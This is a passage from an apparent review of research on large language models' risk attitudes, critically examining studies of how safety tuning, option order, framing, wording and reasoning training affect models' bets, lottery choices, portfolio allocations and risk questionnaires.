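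The bet is also hard to interpret because the winnings may or may not include the stake. If they don't, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet everything. If they do, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and it should bet nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually described itself as risk neutral, so its large bets may reflect a calculation of expected return more than a preference for risk.

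### The correlation with safety

Ouyang and colleagues compared their risk rankings with a safety leaderboard from the company Enkrypt AI. Safer models were more cautious on average, but the relationship was weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation in rank on the willingness question and 8% on the stock question.

Models with different safety rankings also differ in size, age, developer and ability. Ouyang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo is safer and more cautious than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI changed much more than safety training between the two, and GPT-4 Turbo made larger bets. Later OpenAI models don't fit the pattern well either, since they moved closer to risk neutrality from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 in the token lottery that Mikaelson and colleagues used.

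### The tuning experiment

Comparing a model before and after tuning avoids most of these problems. Ouyang and colleagues used 178 examples from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each example contains a user's message with a good and a bad reply. If the user asks how to build a bomb, for instance, the good reply refuses and the bad one explains how. They tuned five models on the whole set: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tuned a separate version of Mistral for each of the three principles.

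| Mistral version | Willingness (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble (A = 1, F = 6) | Stocks (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

All four tuned versions described themselves as risk-averse every time, but only the version tuned on all three principles was clearly more cautious on every task. The versions tuned for helpfulness and for honesty put more into stocks than the original model.

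The figure of 2 to 8% comes from a regression across the five models:

change in risk-taking = a + b × change in ethics score

The ethics score is the percentage of test questions for which the model gives the good answer, so "a 10% rise" means ten percentage points. Such a rise goes with a bet that is $0.81 smaller, or 8% of the $10 available. For stocks, it goes with a drop of 0.26 points on the ten-point scale, which is the low end of the reported range. Because these percentages are relative to the full scale, the same drop would be a larger proportional reduction for a model that took little risk to begin with.

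The regression uses more than 2,000 answers per task but only five changes in ethics score, one for each model. Mistral's average score rose by 47 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the weaker models and provides little evidence about what more safety training would do to a model that has already had a lot.

A low ethics score may reflect guessing rather than poor ethics. A model that guesses between a good and a bad reply gets about 50%, and the original Mistral scored between 47% and 56% on the three principles. Tuning may have taught it how to do the test. Tuning also damaged some of its other abilities, and its accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare these models with copies tuned on 178 examples about something else, which they would need to do to attribute the caution to ethics.

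### Cautious wording, refusals and fixed answers

Tuning might only have taught the models to use cautious words. Ouyang and colleagues note that "risk" appears in some of the harmlessness examples but in none of those for helpfulness or honesty, and that the helpful and honest versions of Mistral still called themselves risk-averse. The word alone therefore probably didn't cause the shift. The models could still have picked up a generally careful tone, which would affect how they describe themselves more than how they invest, and the results for the helpful and honest versions fit that pattern.

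Refusals may also explain some of the apparent caution. The tuned models declined to give a number more often, so Ouyang and colleagues raised the number of trials from 100 to 500. Their regression for the bet still lacks about 15% of the answers. Leaving refusals out keeps them from counting as bets of zero, but a model can also refuse by answering "0". The Mistral version tuned on all three principles bet about $1.05 out of $10, but nothing out of $100 or $1,000 in all 100 trials. If the winnings come on top of the stake, the $1.05 bet implies a CRRA coefficient of about 0.6, which would mean betting about $10.50 out of $100 and $105 out of $1,000. The drop to zero looks more like a rule against gambling larger sums than a stable degree of risk aversion.

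The choice among six gambles has a similar problem. Three of the tuned versions always picked option B, an even chance of 24 or 36. A chooser with a CRRA coefficient between 1.16 and 3.46 would do the same, but so would a model that habitually answers "B". Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the categories when they asked models to describe their own attitude to risk, but they don't mention shuffling the gambles.

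### Whether instructions remove the caution

Ouyang and colleagues then told each Mistral version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The original version bet $8.76 as a risk-loving agent and $1.78 as a risk-averse one. The version tuned on all three principles bet nothing in either role. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence of a lasting bias toward caution.

But the harmless version, whose tuning was closest to usual safety training, responded more strongly than the original, betting $9.00 as a risk lover and $0.10 as a risk-averse agent. And the version tuned on all three principles hardly responded to instructions in either direction when it divided money between stocks and bonds. It scored 3.92 as a risk lover, 3.43 as a risk-neutral agent and 3.61 as a risk-averse one, though it could have gone much lower. The tuning may have made this small model worse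 at following instructions about risk in general, rather than biased it toward caution, since a cautious model should still follow an instruction to be careful. Normal instruction tuning doesn't seem to have this effect, since Wang, Li and Chen found that instruction-tuned models responded to such prompts more strongly than base models.

### Economic forecasts

To see whether the caution matters in practice, Ouyang and colleagues had the Mistral versions read transcripts of earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from 2015 to 2019. For each passage, the model predicted how the company would change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1, "no change" scored 0 and "decrease substantially" scored −1. The original model averaged 0.124, and the version tuned on all three principles averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues warn that companies relying on such a model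 could invest far too little.

However, the answer "no information is provided" also scored 0. Many passages of an earnings call have nothing to do with capital spending, and for those it is the honest answer. An average near zero could therefore come from many such answers rather than from a cautious view of the company.

The role in the prompt doesn't explain the result. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with all five models on 500 transcripts, asking the models to answer as outside investors or as managers of the company. The tuned versions averaged close to zero in both roles, but declining to guess would also give an average near zero.

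Ouyang and colleagues also report that tuning on a single principle improved the forecasts, because those versions' scores were more clearly related to the companies' later spending. The improvement is tiny in practice, since the scores, together with each company's past spending and other characteristics, explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version produced them.

### Utility functions at different stages of training

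Wang, Li and Chen compared models that developers had trained in different ways, and did no tuning of their own. They generated two sets of 10,000 choices between lotteries, each lottery with two possible payoffs and an average payoff between $100 and $1,000. In one set the two lotteries had the same average, and in the other the averages could differ. They then fitted utility functions to each model's choices, assuming that a model picks the riskier lottery more often the greater its advantage in expected utility. Buchanan and Foster made a similar assumption. The table shows the share of new choices that the best function predicted when averages could differ.

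| Model | Type | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialised in mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trained on a larger reasoning model's answers | 60.1% |

Wang, Li and Chen conclude that instruction tuning makes choices more consistent with standard utility functions, while base models and those they call "RLHF-aligned" deviate more. The "RLHF-aligned" group is a poor test of RLHF, because developers also train ordinary instruct models on human preferences. A 50-token limit on its answers put the distilled reasoning model at a particular disadvantage, because it normally writes far more reasoning than that before choosing.

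A fitted risk-aversion coefficient means little when the fit is poor, as the base version of Llama shows. Wang, Li and Chen used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the model's choices. Their initial assumption was that the coefficient averaged 0.80 and had a 94% chance of being below 1.88. After fitting, the average was 0.91 and the 94% interval ran from 0.001 to 1.94, so the model's choices had barely changed the initial assumption. Coefficients in that interval imply valuing an even chance of $50 or $150 at anywhere from about $75 to $100. The instruction-tuned version had a coefficient of 3.53, with an interval from 3.42 to 3.64, which implies a value of about $64 for the same lottery.

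The estimate for the base version of Llama is too vague to show whether tuning made the model much more cautious. A poor fit can also be a fault of the method. Only the Epstein–Zin function predicted the tuned Llama's choices well, while all the others predicted about 56% of them. But for a single lottery, Epstein–Zin ranks options in the same order as a CRRA function with the same coefficient, apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable. A CRRA function with a coefficient of 3.53 should have predicted the choices about as well, so the fitting procedure probably missed that value.

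Qwen's CRRA coefficient was 0.66 in the base version and 0.56 in the tuned version, which shows no sign of added caution. But the two versions have identical accuracies under all six other functions, which suggests a copying error.

### Which part of training sets the default

Other comparisons of base and tuned models more often show a move toward caution. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second pair multiplies both chances by four, so anyone maximising expected utility should choose the same amount both times. The original GPT-3 was no more likely to pick the $3,000 when it became certain. An instruction-tuned successor was 24 percentage points more likely to do so, and one also trained with RLHF was 67 points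 more likely. Tuning seems to have made certainty more attractive, although a base model that ignored the odds altogether would also show no difference.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The average prize is infinite, but people offer only small amounts. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen3 models' bids in 25 of 48 before-and-after comparisons, raised them in 5 and left them unchanged in the other 18.

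A low bid doesn't necessarily reflect a stable attitude to risk, though. Across all 28 models, the median bid for the original game was $10 at a temperature of 0.7. When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the models bid exactly $21, its average prize. Many models therefore bid more for the limited game than for the original, and no degree of risk aversion can explain this, because the limited game can never pay more.

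The same kind of tuning can also have opposite effects on different models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that instruction tuning strengthened the attraction to certainty in Google's T5 but reversed it in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When they tuned each model on the other's data, most versions of T5 still favoured certainty and most versions of OLMo still didn't. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, seems to influence how the model responds to tuning, although many of the 32 biases have little to do with risk.

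Later stages of training may matter less. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares Olmo 3 models at successive points in their training. The conversational and reasoning versions already differed in their choices after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two later stages, one that trains on preferred and rejected answers and one that uses reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference. Developers can add safety examples at any of these stages, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples. That would require two copies of a model trained identically except for the safety examples, and none of these experiments includes such a pair.

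## Effects of option order, framing and presentation

An estimate of a model's caution is useful only if it holds when the same choice is presented differently. Economists call this requirement invariance. A preference between two options should not change when only their labels, order or wording change. For example, an investor who prefers a bond fund to a stock fund should still prefer the bond fund when the stock fund is listed first.

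Changing how two options are presented can reverse a language model's ranking of them, or change only the strength of its preference, which is the gap between their logits. Suppose a model is choosing between a bond fund and a stock fund, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's logit. If the bond fund's logit is otherwise 2 higher than the stock fund's, then at a temperature of 1 the model picks the bond fund 95% of the time when it is listed first and 73% of the time when it is listed second. If the bond fund's logit is otherwise only 0.2 higher, those figures are 77% and 31%, so the model usually picks whichever fund is listed first. Order reverses the model's usual choice whenever it affects the logit gap more than the content of the options does.

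### Consistency in portfolio choices

Before estimating risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster tested whether their twelve models chose consistently between portfolios. On tests of content, the models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. They were also largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred a to b and b to c usually preferred a to c. An intransitive model could pay a small fee for each of several swaps and end up with the portfolio it started with. A model that answered at random would pass half of the transitivity tests. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 86%, and the other eleven models passed about 96% or more.

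The models did much worse when the change should have made no difference. Buchanan and Foster gave them two identical portfolios labelled A and B, which should each get half the probability. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one position.

Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk. This should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a requirement known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster score it with an index:

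I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

Here D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, so an index of 1 means the odds did not change. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.12, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.92, a factor of about 1.2.

However, the index is biased in favour of models with weak preferences. Dividing D by κ, the strength of a model's response to expected return, gives the size of the disturbance in percentage points of return. By this rough measure, the useless third option had an effect of 1.8 points on Gemma 4 and 4.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had the best score on the index.

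Buchanan and Foster tested when position decides a choice by showing the seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counting how often a model favoured the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between the two, and in 42% of near-ties, where the portfolios had about the same estimated utility. The table also gives the average advantage of coming first in points of expected return.

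| Model | Advantage of coming first | Trade-offs decided by position | Near-ties decided by position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6 points | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2.2 points | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 points | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.4 points | 4% | 36% |

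Position effects vary a lot around the averages. Qwen 3 8B slightly favored the first position on average, but it favored the second with a different set of portfolios. Gemma 4 almost always picked the same position when the portfolios were identical, but position decided few of its trade-offs because the model responds so strongly to return and risk.

Buchanan and Foster's figures show position bias in trade-offs, the choices in which a user's risk tolerance matters, although they describe the bias as economically harmless on the grounds that it appears only between identical portfolios. Showing each pair in both orders largely removes the bias from an estimate of risk aversion, but a user normally asks once, in one order, so the bias can still affect the answer they get.

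Asking four of these models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't remove the effect of option order. The advantage of coming first rose from 4.5 to about 14 points of expected return for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral 3, and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B, the second position gained an advantage of about 1.9 points.

### Reasoning and conversational models

None of those models was run as a trained reasoning model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models. It tests 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models are widely used systems such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, seven are open Qwen and Olmo models, and six are versions of Olmo saved partway through training. All of them were given the same three pairs of lotteries.

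| Option A | Option B | Higher expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A, by $0.36 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A, by $500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B, by $0.10 |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at those odds. The options appeared in both orders across prompts, and models had to give the letter of their choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Combining these variations gave 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

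Ge and colleagues then measured the correlation between each model's choices across all the questions and those of a risk-neutral chooser. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they class as conversational, were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the lotteries resemble those on which people are known to depart from expected value. No widely used model matched people's choices well, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

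The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models, more than it affected people, but made almost no difference to the reasoning models.

When shown past payoffs instead of stated odds, the conversational models followed expected value less closely and chose more like humans. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but most of the open reasoning models changed a lot. This matters for investment because an agent usually sees a fund's past returns, not its true odds. Some change is reasonable, though, because the lotteries over $100 and $96 have such similar expected payoffs that a run of past results can easily make the worse one look better.

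Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less, and both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from expected value. Ge and colleagues did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice. A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows the choice cannot have influenced it.

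Three open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-7B-Think, each followed expected value more closely than the conversational model from the same family. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. But such training teaches a model both to do mathematics and to work through a problem before answering, and these comparisons can't separate the two. The benefit also depended on the format. The correlation between a fitted formula and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's choices was 1.00 when the prompt stated the odds, but only 0.54 when it gave past payoffs instead.

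The experiment used only three pairs of lotteries, so it provides little information about exact levels of risk aversion. In the versions with gains and stated odds, a chooser with any CRRA coefficient between about −0.24 and 0.27 would make the same three choices as a risk-neutral one. The fitted prospect theory parameters are even less certain. GPT-5.1's value exponent is 0.87, which on its own implies risk aversion, but its reported 95% interval is 1.28 to 1.35, which implies risk seeking. The exponent for people is 0.87 under one version of prospect theory and 0.04 under another, with the same average error. The contrast between the two types of language model is much better supported than any of these numbers.

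### Gains and losses

Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models were much less consistent between gains and losses than reasoning models were. Their test counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. For example, a model that prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $3,500 should prefer a sure loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000. A risk-neutral chooser would do this, but a risk-averse one could consistently take the sure amount both times, so a low score doesn't prove a framing effect.

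A question that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 avoids this problem. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In total, both versions offer a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the version with gains and gamble in the version with losses.

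*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on this and other classic questions. On six questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 answered one of the six as most people do, Claude 3 Haiku three, and Claude 3 Opus four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, the larger and more advanced models gave answers that were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

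These are famous questions, so the larger models may have reproduced human answers from their training data. But a task involving stock charts gave a similar result. How visually striking a price path was affected the larger models' investments more than the smaller models', and it affects people's investments too. All of these models are several generations old, and none is a reasoning model of the kind whose choices Ge and colleagues found to be close to maximizing expected value.

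Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only slightly more rational, and combining that instruction with further useful information was not effective. Even if the instruction had worked completely, it would not have given the models a particular risk tolerance, because expected utility is compatible with any degree of risk aversion.

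Other models besides Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano also have weak loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg estimated loss aversion (λ) from nine models' choices between gambles and sure amounts. Their estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 to 2.25 for people. If value is otherwise proportional to money, a chooser with a λ of 1.59 accepts a coin flip that could lose £10 if the possible win is more than £15.90, while one with a λ of 2.25 needs more than £22.50. An agent at the low end of the models' range would accept many bets that its user would turn down.

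The same models valued gains and losses quite differently when they rated them. Marks and Vollberg asked the models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, even small sums often got extreme ratings, and eight of the nine models generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains about 50 and large losses about −25. But when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts.

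Marks and Vollberg interpret this as a sign that a model constructs a value when asked rather than looking up a fixed one. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A prompt that shows only "£2" doesn't indicate whether the scale should leave room for £12 or for £12 million, so the model has to assume a range. Choices between two options don't have this problem, so they are better evidence about preferences.

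### Words in place of numbers

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared prizes whose odds were described in words with prizes at stated odds, and found that models often valued the former as if they were less likely than people would assume. People read "likely" as an 80% chance, but Qwen2.5-32B treated a "likely" win as a 65% chance, GPT-5 Mini as 50%, Gemini 2.5 Flash as 46% and Llama-3.1-8B as 42%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a "possible" win as only about a 4% chance, compared with 60% for people. These figures may partly reflect a preference for stated odds over vague ones, which a model could have even if it understood the words as people do.

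Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the numbers in their lotteries with words. They chose the words separately for each of five open models, aiming to match the original odds as that model had interpreted them. If wording did not affect a model's attitude to risk, its prospect theory parameters should have stayed the same. The results for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the five, were as follows.

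| Where words replaced numbers | Value exponent σ | Loss aversion λ | Probability weighting γ | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Safer option, gains only | 0.57 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Safer option, all lotteries | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Riskier option, all lotteries | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Both options, all lotteries | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

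Loss aversion (λ) changed most when words described the riskier option, but in those cases the average error was above 0.20, the limit that Wang, Lin and colleagues set for a reliable fit. Smaller models changed more. Mistral-7B's λ was 0.57 with numbers and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with words.

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that models change their preferences when words express the same odds as numbers, but the words often did not express the same odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, although the model had treated these phrases as 46% and 97.5%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 32% and 68%, which makes the less likely prize about three times as likely as before. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5-14B, and its loss-aversion parameter λ still rose from 1.91 to 2.53 when words replaced all the numbers. However, prospect theory described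 that model's original choices poorly, so the rise is weak evidence. The experiment gives good evidence that models respond to these words very differently from people, and weaker evidence that words alone change a model's attitude to risk.

### No preferences, or preferences with noise

In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, language models' answers to separate questions fit together, at least while the wording stayed the same. This contradicts one reading of the results above, that models have no risk preferences and improvise an answer to each prompt. If they improvised, their rankings should often form cycles, and risk aversion estimated from one set of questions should be a poor guide to another. Instead, cycles were rare, and when Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs of portfolios with random ones, no open-weight model's β changed by more than about 12%.

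The other reading is that models have preferences, which researchers measure with some noise. If so, reversals should occur mostly among near-ties, as they did in the tests of position, and changes of wording should have small effects that average out. The effects of wording were small for some models. Across three wordings of the portfolio question, β stayed between 0.0031 and 0.0036 for Qwen 3 8B and between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for Gemma 4 31B. Exceptions include Llama 3.1 8B, whose β fell almost to zero when the options appeared as a compact list.

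Random noise can't explain a change that large, because these estimates come from the logits, which are always the same for the same prompt. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the wording is better understood as one cause of its risk attitude than as measurement error. Averaging over many wordings would give a more stable estimate, but a user who asks in one particular way could still get much more or less risk than the average.

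The consistency of reasoning models is harder to interpret. In each of the three pairs of lotteries, one option has the higher expected payoff, so a model that chooses by calculating expected payoffs will give the same answer in any order or format. Its consistency could reflect a stable preference for risk neutrality or just a habit of doing the arithmetic. Testing trade-offs between a portfolio's return and its risk would help distinguish these explanations, because calculation alone doesn't determine how much return is worth a given amount of risk. A model with a stable risk attitude should choose the same portfolio regardless of order or wording, while one that relies on arithmetic might change its choice.

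## Consistency across questionnaires, lotteries and practical decisions

GPT-4o looked cautious in Song and colleagues' lotteries but fairly bold on Charles Schwab's questionnaire. A model can be consistent in some ways and inconsistent in others. Its decisions are repeatable if it makes the same choice each time it gets the same task. Its ranking is stable if it is more cautious than the same other models in every task. Its level of risk aversion is stable if, for example, the CRRA coefficient from its lottery choices also predicts how it divides a portfolio.

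Models can keep the same ranking by caution across tasks even if their levels of caution change. For example, every model could be more cautious in decisions about patients than in decisions about money, and the most cautious model could still come first in both. A stable ranking is enough for a company that wants the most cautious model available, but a user with a particular risk tolerance needs a model whose level of caution stays the same.

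### Six models in three simulated jobs

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three simulated jobs. In each job, participants rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100 and made a decision. If two models each rate a market's risk at 60 but one buys more of the most volatile asset, their views of the market's overall risk can't explain the difference.

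In the first task, the participant flew a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rated the danger. Sun and colleagues counted moves up or down the grid as cautious and moves toward the goal as aggressive. In the second, the participant watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). Lower numbers counted as more cautious. In the third, the participant saw past prices for three assets with low, medium and high volatility, and divided money among them. A larger share in the most volatile asset counted as more aggressive.

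Urgency already had five levels. For the other two jobs, a clustering algorithm sorted the decisions of all participants into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Sun and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model and job with ordered logistic regression:

log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here Y is the decision category and x is the danger rating divided by 100. The θ values set the boundaries between categories, and β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. The estimates of β were negative, which means that models became more cautious as their danger ratings rose. The fitted probabilities give an expected decision E(x) at every danger rating, and the measure of risk attitude is the average height of that curve:

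A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

If the expected decision falls in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger, A is 3. If it falls from 4 to 1, A is 2.5, which indicates a more cautious model.

Each model completed 100 trials per job under varying conditions. To measure repeatability, Sun and colleagues also ran three fixed conditions per job 30 times each, with no memory between runs. The table shows how much the danger ratings varied, as a percentage of their average, and how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar. Both figures are averages over the three jobs. The ranks run from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (least cautious).

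| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common decision | Drone rank | Triage rank | Portfolio rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

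Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were almost perfectly repeatable. Grok 4 had the least repeatable decisions, especially in triage, where it made its most common decision only 66% of the time. Qwen3-Max had the least repeatable danger ratings, mainly because of the drone job. These figures measure only how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. A model could give the same answer 30 times and still change it when the options appear in a different order.

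### How well the ranking holds

Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models keep the same attitude to risk, relative to the other models, across jobs. Their strongest evidence is that the models' rankings are identical in all three jobs, but only when Grok 4 is excluded. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model as a drone pilot and the most cautious in the other two jobs.

With all six models, the triage and portfolio rankings are still identical. The drone ranking's correlation (Kendall's tau) with each of them is only 0.33, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.469). Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The drone ranking reverses five of the 15 pairs, those that include Grok 4, so tau is (10 − 5)/15. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among all three rankings, falls from 1 to 0.62 when Grok 4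 is included (p ≈ 0.10).

The agreement among the other five models is still unlikely to be luck. Three random rankings of five models would all match only once in 14,400 times, or at most once in 2,400 if researchers could choose which of six models to drop. But a company that knew only the drone results would have avoided Grok 4 as the most aggressive model, even though it was the most cautious with money.

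The drone measure itself may explain Grok 4's reversal. The wind pushes the drone only along the rows of the grid, so moving up or down can't correct for it. Those moves mostly help the drone get around walls, so a model that makes many of them may be taking a different route rather than being careful. The danger rating also depends more on the model's behaviour here than in the other jobs, because the model gives it after reading a summary of the flight that includes its collisions. Clumsy flying can therefore make the same grid seem more dangerous.

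The portfolio job only partly separates how a model perceives risk from its attitude toward risk. The simulation uses the same expected log return for all three assets, so the volatile one offers almost no reward for its extra risk. The models saw past prices but weren't told this. A model that bought a lot of the volatile asset may have liked risk, or it may have expected a recent rise to continue. A single rating of overall market risk can't show which explanation is right.

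The models' ranking by responsiveness to danger, measured by β, was not consistent across jobs. A model that quickly becomes more cautious as a patient's condition worsens may therefore be slow to adjust its portfolio as markets become turbulent, even if its average caution relative to other models is similar in both jobs.

Sun and colleagues' method can't show whether a model is equally risk-averse in each job, because category 3 in drone flying and category 3 in investing don't represent the same amount of risk. Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments suggest that risk aversion changes with the setting, since GPT-5.6 Sol was far more cautious in their pension fund scenario than in their token lottery.

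The six models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the 100 people. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, but they didn't test any models without it. Six people chosen at random would also usually cover a narrower range than all 100.

### Risk scales and role-play

Questionnaires are much easier to run than simulated jobs. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2025), Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave twelve models a 50-item version of the DOSPERT scale, with ten items for each of its five areas of life. Each item is answered from 1 to 5, and scores are percentages of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20.

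Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest total score, 38.4, and Llama 3.2 3B the highest, 61.2. Six models each took the test five times, and their scores were fairly repeatable. Llama's scores varied most but stayed between 58 and 64. Rankings changed more between areas of life. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had the second-lowest score for social risks and the second-highest for financial risks.

Zeng and colleagues also wrote an ethical scale of 106 items, such as falsifying time records to claim overtime pay, with ratings from 1 to 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer it. Eight models completed both this scale and DOSPERT. Their ranking on the ethical scale had a rank correlation below 0.3 with their total DOSPERT scores and about 0.6 with their scores on DOSPERT's ten ethical items. Still, GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4-9B both scored 22 on those ten items but differed widely on the longer scale, where GPT-4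 Turbo scored 16, close to the minimum of 14, and GLM-4-9B scored 39.

In another test, the models answered as members of different social groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's DOSPERT score was 58.8 as a man and 41.2 as a woman. On the ethical scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16 without a role, 44 as an artist and 15 as someone with a doctorate. Zeng and colleagues interpret these differences as stereotypes about the groups. The differences also show that a role description can change a model's score without mentioning risk. The study included no decisions with payoffs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo would also place larger bets as an artist.

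### When a high score only means high numbers

Every item on these scales asks about taking a risk or breaking a rule, so a model that tends to choose high numbers will look risk-seeking whatever the items are about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this habit from a real attitude with a simple model of each answer:

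x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

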